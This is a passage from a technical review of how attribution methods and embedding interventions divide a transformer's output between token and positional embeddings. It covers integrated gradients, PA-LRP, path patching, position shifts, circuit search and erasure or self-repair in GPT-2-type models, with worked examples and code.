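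Unlike frozen attention, this method lets the weights change along the path. To apply it to the two-token example, keep the query fixed and choose baselines that give both tokens values of 0 and equal positional scores. At a fraction $t$ of the way along the path, the values are $2t$ and $-2t$ and the first token's score is higher by $3t$. The head's contribution is then

$$F(t) = 2t\,\tanh(1.5\,t)$$

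which rises from 0 to 1.81. Integrating the two sources of change separately gives 1.14 logits to the token embeddings and 0.67 to the positional embeddings. Other paths between the same endpoints give different answers:

| Path | Tokens | Positions |
|---|---|---|
| Change the tokens first, then the positions | 0 | 1.81 |
| Change the positions first, then the tokens | 1.81 | 0 |
| Change both together in a straight line | 1.14 | 0.67 |

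If the tokens change first, the head still weights them equally, so their values of 2 and −2 cancel until the positions change. If the positions change first, the weights shift, but this has no effect on the output until the tokens change. The effect therefore depends on both embeddings, and the straight-line path, which changes them together, divides it according to how quickly each one's part grows.

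The choice of baselines matters at least as much as the path. Many analyses replace the words with a neutral token but keep the same positions. Then $p_j - p'_j$ is zero, so position receives no attribution, however the model uses it. Using the mean token embedding and the mean positional embedding as baselines allows both to receive attribution. It also leaves $e_j - e'_j$ and $p_j - p'_j$ unchanged when a constant vector is added to every row of one embedding table and subtracted from every row of the other.

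Zero vectors lack this independence and cause a further problem in GPT-2. The first normalization rescales $t(e+p)$ to almost the same vector for every $t$ that isn't close to zero. Nearly all the change in the first layer's output therefore happens near $t=0$, where evenly spaced points along the path can easily miss it.

Integrated gradients can also differ sharply from other methods in how it credits the tokens themselves. For the prompt "The capital of France is", Hong and colleagues report that it assigned 84% of the credit for " Paris" to "capital" and none to "France", while DePass assigned 52% to "capital" and 30% to "France".

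### Positional-aware relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes an output score backwards through the model, using a rule for each operation to divide relevance among its inputs. The relevance should add up to the same total at every layer, a property called conservation. Bakish and colleagues observe that earlier LRP methods for transformers gave no relevance to position. Their method, PA-LRP, extends AttnLRP with rules that assign relevance to position, and they use AttnLRP as their baseline.

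For a positional embedding added at the input, let $z = e + p$ and let $R(z)$ be the relevance of each entry of $z$. The rule is

$$R(p) = p\odot\frac{R(z)}{e+p+\epsilon}$$

where the division is entry by entry and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Replacing the first *p* on the right with *e* gives the token's share. If an entry of *e* is 3, the matching entry of *p* is 1 and the relevance is 2, then *e* gets 1.5 and *p* gets 0.5.

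In a model without layers, the relevance of each entry of $z$ is that entry times its weight in the logit difference, so the rule gives *p* exactly its direct contribution. In a model with layers, each entry's relevance also reflects what the layers did with $z$, so the rule covers indirect effects as well. The rule assumes that *e* and *p* were influential in proportion to their size in each entry.

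The shares can be very large when the entries have opposite signs. If *e* contributes 3, *p* contributes −2.9 and the relevance is 2, then *e* gets 60 and *p* gets −58 (ignoring $\epsilon$).

### Rules for rotary encoding and ALiBi

For rotary encoding, Bakish and colleagues assign relevance to the rotation matrix at each layer. For position $i$, with $\tilde q_i$ and $\tilde k_i$ as the rotated query and key, the rule is

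$$R(\text{rotation}_i) = \tfrac{1}{2}R(\tilde q_i) + \tfrac{1}{2}R(\tilde k_i)$$

This comes from AttnLRP's rule for multiplication, which divides relevance equally between the two things multiplied.

As a result, "positional" relevance is always half the relevance that reaches the rotated queries and keys, whether or not distance influenced the attention weights. At position 0, the rotation angle is zero, so the matrix leaves the query unchanged but still gets half the relevance. The resulting map shows where queries and keys mattered, but not whether this was because of content or position.

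The rule for ALiBi first uses the addition rule to separate the distance penalty from the rest of the attention score, then divides the penalty's relevance between the two positions in proportion to their position numbers. For positions 100 and 99, the shares are 100 and 99 times the penalty's relevance, although the penalty depends only on the distance of 1. The experiments don't include an ALiBi model.

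Bakish and colleagues also offer a proof that ignoring position can make LRP fail completely. In their example, a single ALiBi attention step has queries and keys of zero and the same value vector at both positions. Existing rules give both tokens zero relevance, even though position determines the output. But the calculation leaves out softmax, which would make the weights add up to 1. An average of identical values is the same whatever the weights, so position would then have no effect. The two-token example is a better argument because its values differ and position still affects the output with softmax.

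### Results for language models

Bakish and colleagues score each token by adding up its own relevance and its positional relevance from every layer, keeping only positive entries. They test the scores by masking tokens. In the generation test, they add tokens back from the most relevant to the least. If the ranking is good, the model's answer returns early and the area under the activation curve (AUAC) is large. AU-MSE, the area under the squared error, should be low.

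LLaMA 3 8B, without further training, gave these results in the generation test:

| Relevance used | Multiple choice, AUAC | Multiple choice, AU-MSE | Next token, AUAC | Next token, AU-MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP baseline | 0.365 | 66.399 | 0.559 | 41.704 |
| Position only | 0.374 | 61.014 | 0.557 | 40.538 |
| Both | 0.377 | 61.285 | 0.562 | 40.474 |

Adding positional relevance improved multiple-choice AUAC by about 3% but next-token AUAC by only 0.5%. Bakish and colleagues suggest the next-token gain was smaller because individual tokens matter less in the longer Wikipedia texts used for that task. For multiple choice, positional relevance alone had a lower error than positional and token relevance combined, so adding token relevance didn't always help. The results have no error margins, so the smallest differences are hard to interpret.

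They also tested three models trained to classify film reviews and reported that PA-LRP beat the baseline on every measure. But their figures show that when the test removed tokens, Tiny-LLaMA's error was higher with PA-LRP (4.082) than with the baseline (4.030). They also claim a 51.41% improvement for the same model in the generation test, but that figure is for the position-only version. The combined method reduced the error from 8.065 to 4.915, or by 39%.

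The gains depend on collecting positive relevance separately at each layer. Without this step, AUAC in the generation test fell from 0.796 to 0.759 in LLaMA 2 7B, below the baseline's 0.779. Some of the advantage may therefore come from how PA-LRP collects relevance from queries and keys, rather than from anything specific to position. A useful control would collect the same amounts at each layer and assign them to content.

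None of the language-model results test the addition rule, because LLaMA models have no *p* in the residual stream.

### The addition rule in DeiT

DeiT, an image classifier, cuts a picture into square patches, converts each patch into a vector and adds a learned positional embedding to it. According to Bakish and colleagues, position accounts for 16.75% of total relevance in the smallest version of DeiT, 22.39% in the middle one and 9.22% in the largest.

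When patches were removed starting with the least relevant, PA-LRP preserved the model's original prediction better than the baseline at all three model sizes, by an average of 3.97 points. When the most relevant patches were removed first, which should make the model fail quickly, PA-LRP did worse than the baseline in three of six comparisons, by at most 1.2 points. Its maps also matched object outlines slightly better, which suggests that they cover more of the object but doesn't establish that the model used those areas.

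The percentages depend on the arbitrary zero point between the two embeddings. DeiT adds a bias to every patch vector, so a constant can move from the position table to that bias without changing any prediction. For the single entry from before, with a relevance of 2, moving a constant of 2 has this effect:

| | *e* | *p* | Relevance of *e* | Relevance of *p* | Sum of positive relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
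| Original | 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Shifted | 5 | −1 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 |

The two shares still add up to 2, so the addition rule conserves relevance. Discarding the negative share raises the patch's final score from 2 to 2.5, so relevance is no longer conserved. The shift can therefore change how patches rank as well as how relevance is divided between content and position. Integrated gradients avoids the problem when its baselines come from the two tables, but the addition rule always measures from zero. Subtracting the mean patch bias and the mean positional embedding, and treating their sum as a third input, would fix the zero point here too.

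The masking tests can't determine which zero point is right. They remove whole patches or tokens and never change the positional embedding by itself, so they test the ranking of places in the input, not the percentage that PA-LRP assigns to position.

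## Testing an attribution by changing the embeddings

An analyst can test how a method divides credit between *e* and *p* by replacing one vector and keeping the other. The result depends on the replacement vector and on where in the model the change takes effect.

### In the final sum, at the input, or for one head

The narrowest change affects only the final sum. The analyst runs the model normally, then replaces *p* with another vector $p'$ in the residual stream after the last layer. No layer receives the new vector, so with the frozen scale $s$, the logit difference changes by

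$$\frac{u\cdot(p'-p)}{s}$$

This is a direct effect. The calculation is the same as direct logit attribution, so it isn't an independent test of that method. If the analyst recomputes the scale, the sign of the effect can even reverse, as it did for *p* in the four-number example.

Replacing *p* at the input measures the total effect, because every layer then computes its output from the new vector.

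An analyst can also change *p* for a single head, or only for that head's queries. The stream that a head in layer 3 receives still contains *p* as a term. Adding $p'-p$ to the head's query input before normalization replaces *p* with $p'$ in that input, and leaves the head's keys and values and the layer's other heads unchanged. Later layers then run as usual.

In the two-token example, position made a head contribute 1.81 logits by raising one token's attention score. If *p* doesn't affect the values or the logits directly, removing it from the final sum changes nothing, so its direct effect is 0. Giving both tokens the same positional vector at the input reduces the head's contribution to 0, so the total effect of position is 1.81. Making that change only for the head's keys also reduces the contribution to 0, while making it only for the values leaves it at 1.81. Both measurements are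 correct, and they differ because position acts through the keys.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) developed path patching, a general method for such tests, in *Interpretability in the Wild*. It replaces one head's output with that head's output on a second prompt, holds all other heads at their original outputs, and records the changed input to a chosen later component. A final run uses that input and recomputes everything after it. The method also recomputes the MLP layers between the two components, so it includes routes through those layers.

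Ran-Milo and colleagues found that later layers of GPT-2 small depended on a version of the positional embedding *p* that the first MLP layer had transformed. Adding the change $p'-p$ directly to a later head's input would miss that dependence.

The following code makes all three changes for the last token of the John and Mary prompt, using the model, stored run and tokens from the earlier example. It replaces the token's positional embedding with the one for position 500.

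```python
last = model.to_tokens(prompt).shape[1] - 1
change = model.W_pos[500] - model.W_pos[last]
u = model.W_U[:, A] - model.W_U[:, B]
s = cache["ln_final.hook_scale"][0, -1]

def at_input(p, hook):
    p = p.clone()
    p[:, last] += change
    return p

def one_query(x, hook):
    x = x.clone()
    x[:, last, 5] += change        # head 5 only
    return x

def diff(hooks):
    z = model.run_with_hooks(prompt, fwd_hooks=hooks)[0, -1]
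    return (z[A] - z[B]).item()

model.set_use_split_qkv_input(True)
base = diff([])
print((change @ u / s).item())
print(diff([("hook_pos_embed", at_input)]) - base)
print(diff([("blocks.3.hook_q_input", one_query)]) - base)
```

The three results are the direct effect, the total effect, and the effect through one head's queries.

### Zero, mean and swapped vectors

GPT-2 adds a positional embedding to every token embedding, so replacing *p* with a zero vector gives the model an input unlike any it was trained on. The replacement also changes the size of the token term after the first normalization. With the earlier lengths of 4 for *e* and 3 for *p*, the token term goes from 0.8 of the input's length to 1, so the first layer receives a token term 25% larger.

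The result of zeroing *p* also depends on *c*, the constant vector that can be added to every token embedding and subtracted from every positional embedding without changing their sum. Two models that make identical predictions could therefore respond differently to the same test.

Replacing *p* with the mean positional embedding $\bar p$ avoids this problem, but $\bar p$ isn't the embedding of any position either. GPT-2 small's positional embeddings form a helix with about two turns. Averaging largely cancels the turns, so $\bar p$ lies near the helix's axis, not on the curve.

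| Change | Vector the model receives | Occurs in training? | Depends on *c*? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero for *p* | $e$ | No | Yes |
| Mean for *p* | $e+\bar p$ | No | No |
| Another position's *p* | $e+p_j$ | Yes, but not at this place in a text | No |
| Another token's *e* | $e'+p$ | Yes | No |

Swapping *e* for another token's embedding is the same as typing a different word, so it is the safest of these changes. Swapping a single *p* breaks the order of positions. In the code above, the last token directly follows position 13 or so but has the vector for position 500.

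Wang and colleagues replaced each attention head's output with its mean rather than with zero, because later components might rely on the average output as a constant and because using zero gave noisy results. One name always occurs twice in their test sentences, so a mean over those sentences would still carry the information that some name is repeated. They averaged over sentences with three different names instead.

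The same mistake is easy to make with *p*. If all test prompts have the same length, replacing *p* at the last position with its average over those prompts changes nothing, because every prompt already has the same vector there. Averaging over the whole position table prevents this.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how the choice of replacement affects the final normalization scale. They replaced the output of one head in Pythia-160M and examined the 2% of tokens where that head had the largest direct effect. The scale fell on 100% of those tokens when the replacement was zero, 98.75% when it was the mean, and 90.66% when it was the head's output on other text. Because the stream is divided by this scale, a lower scale enlarges everything that remains in the stream. For another head, zeroing a positive contribution sometimes raised the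 correct token's logit. They recommend either not using zero as the replacement or holding the normalization fixed.

### Giving neighbouring positions the same vector

In GPT-2 small, 69 of the 144 heads attend more to the previous token, on average, than to the token at any other distance. These heads might find the previous token by comparing positional embeddings. We can test this by averaging the rows of the position table in groups of five, ten or twenty, which gives all positions in a group the same positional embedding *p*.

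The model's output barely changes. One test prompt contains several requests to repeat a string, each with the correct reply, and ends with a request to repeat " apple orange". GPT-2 small gives " apple" or a variant of it more than 99% of the probability. Reversing the two words gives " orange" more than 99%. Performance starts to break down only with groups of around 50 or 100 positions.

Three of the strongest previous-token heads, in layers 2, 3 and 4 (counting from zero), also keep nearly the same attention patterns, so they don't need the exact differences between neighbouring rows of the table. The model may still need *p*, because averaging removes only fine detail. On a wave with a period of 512 positions, ten neighbouring positions span about 6 degrees and 100 span about 70.

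The heads can get the missing positional information from what earlier layers add to the residual stream, since the causal mask makes those layers' outputs depend on position. Blocking attention from every fifth position to the one before it in layers 0 to 3 disrupts the previous-token head in layer 4, even when the positional embeddings are unchanged.

The head in layer 2 appears to work by elimination. It gives higher scores to later positions and lower scores to tokens that match the current one. The causal mask excludes everything after the current token, so the previous token usually has the highest remaining score. This explains why the head performs worse when the same token occurs twice in a row.

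By layer 2, the positional component of the stream forms a different helix from the one in the position table, although it lies in nearly the same dimensions. Averaging this component over groups of ten positions just before the layer-2 head badly disrupts that head's attention. The same change before the layer-4 head has little effect, because that head mainly combines what earlier previous-token heads have written. So the model recovers when positional detail is removed at the input, but the layer-2 head fails when the same detail is removed just before it.

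These results are based mostly on individual prompts and attention maps. The average loss on a large body of text would better show how much each grouping reduces performance.

### Shifting a whole text

In *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings*, Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2022) moved every token in a sentence later by the same number of positions, $k$, so the input for token $i$ became $e_i + p_{i+k}$. The distances between tokens stayed the same, so the shift would make no difference to a model that used only relative distances.

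They tested RoBERTa, BART, GPT-2 and OPT on BLiMP, a set of 67,000 sentence pairs. A model scores a point when it gives the grammatical sentence in a pair a lower perplexity than the ungrammatical one. Shifting the positions lowered the scores of every model except RoBERTa. Of the many starting positions tested, GPT-2 gave more than 70% of sentences their lowest perplexity with no shift.

On six other tasks, they tested OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters. Shifting the positions usually reduced performance sharply when the prompt contained no examples. With five examples, performance fell by 2 to 40%, and larger models were more sensitive. But the effect was erratic. The 30-billion-parameter model did best at recognizing paraphrases with a shift of 300 positions and no examples.

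In their code, GPT-2 medium predicts " Paris" after "The capital of France is" at the normal positions, but " the" when the sentence starts about ten positions later. The shifted version also adds two special tokens at the front, so the shift may not be the only cause of the change.

These drops don't show that GPT-2 treats position 100 as meaningful in itself, because shifting a sentence also makes the positional embedding conflict with the causal mask. In training, a token at position 100 always has 100 tokens before it, but in a shifted sentence it may have only one or two. Sinha and colleagues suggest a mismatch of this kind as the likely reason GPT-2 and OPT did worse than RoBERTa. They also kept the special token at the front in its normal position, which left a gap between it and the sentence.

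Together, the averaging and shift experiments show that GPT-2 tolerates a slightly imprecise position much better than a wrong one. Averaging ten neighbouring rows moves each positional embedding only slightly along the helix, while a shift of 100 positions turns it by about 70 degrees.

An analyst can measure how much of a shift's effect is direct by computing $u\cdot(p_{i+k}-p_i)/s$ for the last token and comparing it with the full change in the logit difference. If the direct part is small, the attention and MLP layers must account for most of the change.

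Shifting every position by the same amount should have no such effect on rotary models, whose attention scores depend on position only through the distance between tokens. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) measured text classifiers and found that the shift affected those with learned absolute positions, but not those based on Qwen3 or ModernBERT, which use rotary encoding, or a model trained without any positional term.

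### Information about position without the vector *p*

An attention head can write information about a word's position without copying the positional embedding for that position. Wang and colleagues found this kind of information in GPT-2 small, using prompts like the one about John and Mary.

The four heads that suppress the repeated name, in layers 7 and 8, write two signals to the last position. The token signal identifies the repeated name, and the position signal identifies where that name first occurred.

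To separate the signals, Wang and colleagues changed the prompts. Replacing both names with random ones, while keeping the pattern of repetition, preserves only the position signal. Swapping the first two names while repeating the same name later keeps the token signal and inverts the position signal. Making Mary the repeated name inverts both. They ran the model on each changed prompt, copied the four heads' output into a run on the original prompt, and recomputed the rest of the model. The logit differences between the correct name and the repeated one were:

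| | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original token signal | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random token signal | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted token signal | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Inverting the position signal alone makes the model prefer the wrong name. Inverting the token signal alone only halves the logit difference. The whole table fits the formula

$$2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

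with an average error of about 7% of the original logit difference. Each $S$ is 1 for an original signal and −1 for an inverted one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 for a random name.

These coefficients don't measure the contributions of *p* and *e*, because Wang and colleagues never changed the embedding tables. They also tried prompts with a longer opening, which moved both occurrences of the repeated name to later positions but kept the distance between them. This changed every relevant *p* without changing the signal. When they used the four heads' output from those prompts, the logit difference was 3.57, compared with 3.56 before.

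Wang and colleagues think the signal mostly represents the distance between the two occurrences. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) instead describes it as representing whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. The longer opening preserves both the distance and the order, so it doesn't show which description is right. Adding words between the two clauses would change the distance without changing the order.

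The position signal comes from earlier heads that attend from the second occurrence of the name to the first, or to the token after it. Copying those heads' output from prompts with altered positions had at least 88% of the effect of copying the four later heads' output, while copying it from prompts with different names in the same places had less than 8%. These heads might transform copies of *p*, but Wang and colleagues didn't test this.

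*MIB* (2025), a later benchmark for interpretability methods, also treats the token and position of the repeated name as separate variables in its model of this task.

### *e* and *p* in a circuit search

A circuit search automates tests like these to find the part of a model responsible for a behaviour. It represents the model as a graph, with components as nodes and the connections between them as edges. It then replaces the value passing along each edge with the value from a corrupted input, and discards the edges where this makes little difference.

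The graph can include *e* and *p* as separate nodes, but that helps only if the corrupted input changes both. If the two prompts have the same length, replacing *p* with its value from the other prompt has no effect. The search therefore discards every edge from *p*, even if the model depends on position.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes this problem in small transformers built by Tracr, a tool that turns a known program into model weights. The search missed the components that depended only on positional embeddings until the researchers randomized those embeddings in the corrupted inputs. They could tell that components were missing because they knew the correct circuit in advance. The same omission would go unnoticed in GPT-2, where there is no known circuit to compare against.

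Giving each position its own nodes doesn't separate the two embeddings either. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) has an embedding node at every position and distinguishes the edges into each head's queries, keys and values. But it treats embeddings as a single type of node, so an edge from the embedding node at position 5 carries both the token and positional embeddings. An analyst could separate them by splitting that node into a token node and a positional node, each with its own edges.

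### Large credits that cancel

Suppose *e* contributes 3 to a logit difference, and a later head computes −*e* from *e* and adds it to the stream. Direct logit attribution credits *e* with 3 and the head with −3. Removing *e* at the input removes both contributions, so the logit difference doesn't change. Elhage and colleagues had seen only hints of such erasure.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in a four-layer model of the GPT-2 type. The model has a width of 512, learned positional embeddings, and separate tables for embedding and unembedding. To track how much of a vector $b$ remains in a stream $a$, they used the projection ratio

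$$\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert b\rVert^2}$$

which is 1 if $b$ is fully present, provided the rest of the stream is perpendicular to it.

On 300 samples of training text, the ratio for one first-layer head's output was about 1 after the head wrote it and stayed close to 1 through the second layer. It fell to 0.12 after attention in the third layer, where six of the eight heads wrote in the opposite direction. Together, those six heads typically removed about 91% of the first-layer head's output.

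Janiak and colleagues also tested whether the six heads were responding to the first head. They subtracted the first head's output from the input to the six heads' values but left it in the residual stream. The ratio after the third layer's attention was then 0.91 instead of 0.12, so most of the erasure depended on the first head's output being present in that input.

They then attributed the logit difference between the model's two most likely next tokens at every position in 30 text samples. The first head's contribution had a correlation of −0.70 with that of the erasing heads. On average, the erasing heads removed about 61% of the contribution that direct logit attribution assigned to the first head.

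A plausible attribution can be misleading in such a model. For a prompt about an object in a cupboard, "either on the top or on the", the model's logit for " bottom" was 1.07 higher than its logit for " top", and the first head appeared to contribute to this difference. But when Janiak and colleagues replaced the head's input with 300 unrelated texts, its contribution hardly changed, while the contributions of the other heads they checked changed greatly. The first head therefore raised " bottom" relative to " top" whether or not the prompt made it the better answer.

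This is strong evidence about one head in one small model. It doesn't show how often larger models erase earlier vectors, and the study didn't test the token embedding.

GPT-2's token embedding is a good candidate for erasure, because tied embeddings make it raise the current token's logit and the layers have to outweigh that effect. But opposite credits alone don't prove that a layer erased *e*, because a head could lower the current token's logit in response to something earlier in the text.

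Changing only the last token can separate these cases. Let $g$ be the difference between the residual streams of two such runs at the last position. At the input, *p* cancels and $g$ is exactly the difference between the two token embeddings. The code below measures how much of that difference remains after each layer of GPT-2 small:

```python
_, run1 = model.run_with_cache("She bought an apple")
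_, run2 = model.run_with_cache("She bought an orange")

x1 = run1.accumulated_resid(-1)[:, 0, -1]
x2 = run2.accumulated_resid(-1)[:, 0, -1]
g = x1 - x2
print(g @ g[0] / (g[0] @ g[0]))
```

The first number is always 1. A fall towards zero means later layers have written the opposite of the original difference. The earlier tokens are the same in both runs, so changing the last token must have caused any difference in what the layers wrote. Using two tokens also removes the constant *c*, which would affect the projection ratio of a single embedding.

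### Layers that make up for a loss

Erasure makes an attribution larger than the effect of removing a component. Compensation does the same, because a later layer increases its own contribution after the removal. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three of the main heads that copy the correct name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads began copying the name instead.

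McGrath and colleagues found both causes in the Chinchilla model. After they replaced one attention layer's output, a later attention layer contributed more, and MLP layers that had counteracted the original contribution did so less. In the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Replacing an early layer, by contrast, had large total effects but almost no direct effect.

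Rushing and Nanda removed individual heads and looked for compensation on ordinary text instead of prompts about facts. They found it in several model families, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the correct token's logit ended up higher than before the removal.

Part of the effect comes from the final normalization, even if no later layer responds. If $S$ and $S'$ are the scales before and after the change, $z$ is the original logit, measured from the average over the vocabulary, and $\Delta D$ is the change in the removed head's direct effect, then

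$$\Delta z = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)z + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta D$$

Suppose the logit is 15 and removing a head takes away a direct contribution of 0.5. If the old scale is 2% higher than the new one, the formula gives 0.3 − 0.51 = −0.21, so the small change in scale offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat the figure as a rough guide.

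None of these studies removed *e* or *p*, and compensation should work differently for the two. The token embedding at the last position is the model's only record of which token is there, so if an analyst replaces it at the input, later layers can only guess the token from context. The early layers in McGrath and colleagues' experiment are therefore a better comparison than the middle ones. The model can also get position from the causal mask, which is why GPT-2 small can still find the previous token after the positional embedding table loses its fine detail.

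### When attribution and intervention disagree

| Disagreement | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| *e* has a large credit, but replacing it at the input changes little | A later layer erases it | Change only the last token and measure how much of the difference remains after each layer |
| *p* has a large credit, but replacing it changes little | Layers recover position from the causal mask, or the replacement is nearly the same vector | Use a more distant position, then compare each layer's contribution before and after |
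| *p* has almost no credit, but replacing it changes a lot | It acts through attention or MLP layers | Change it for one head's queries, keys or values at a time |
| A credit is positive, but removing the vector from the final sum raises the logit difference | The final scale changed | Repeat with the scale frozen |
| Zeroing *p* has a much larger effect than its credit or a swap suggests | The model received an input unlike any in training | Use the mean of the position table and several swaps |
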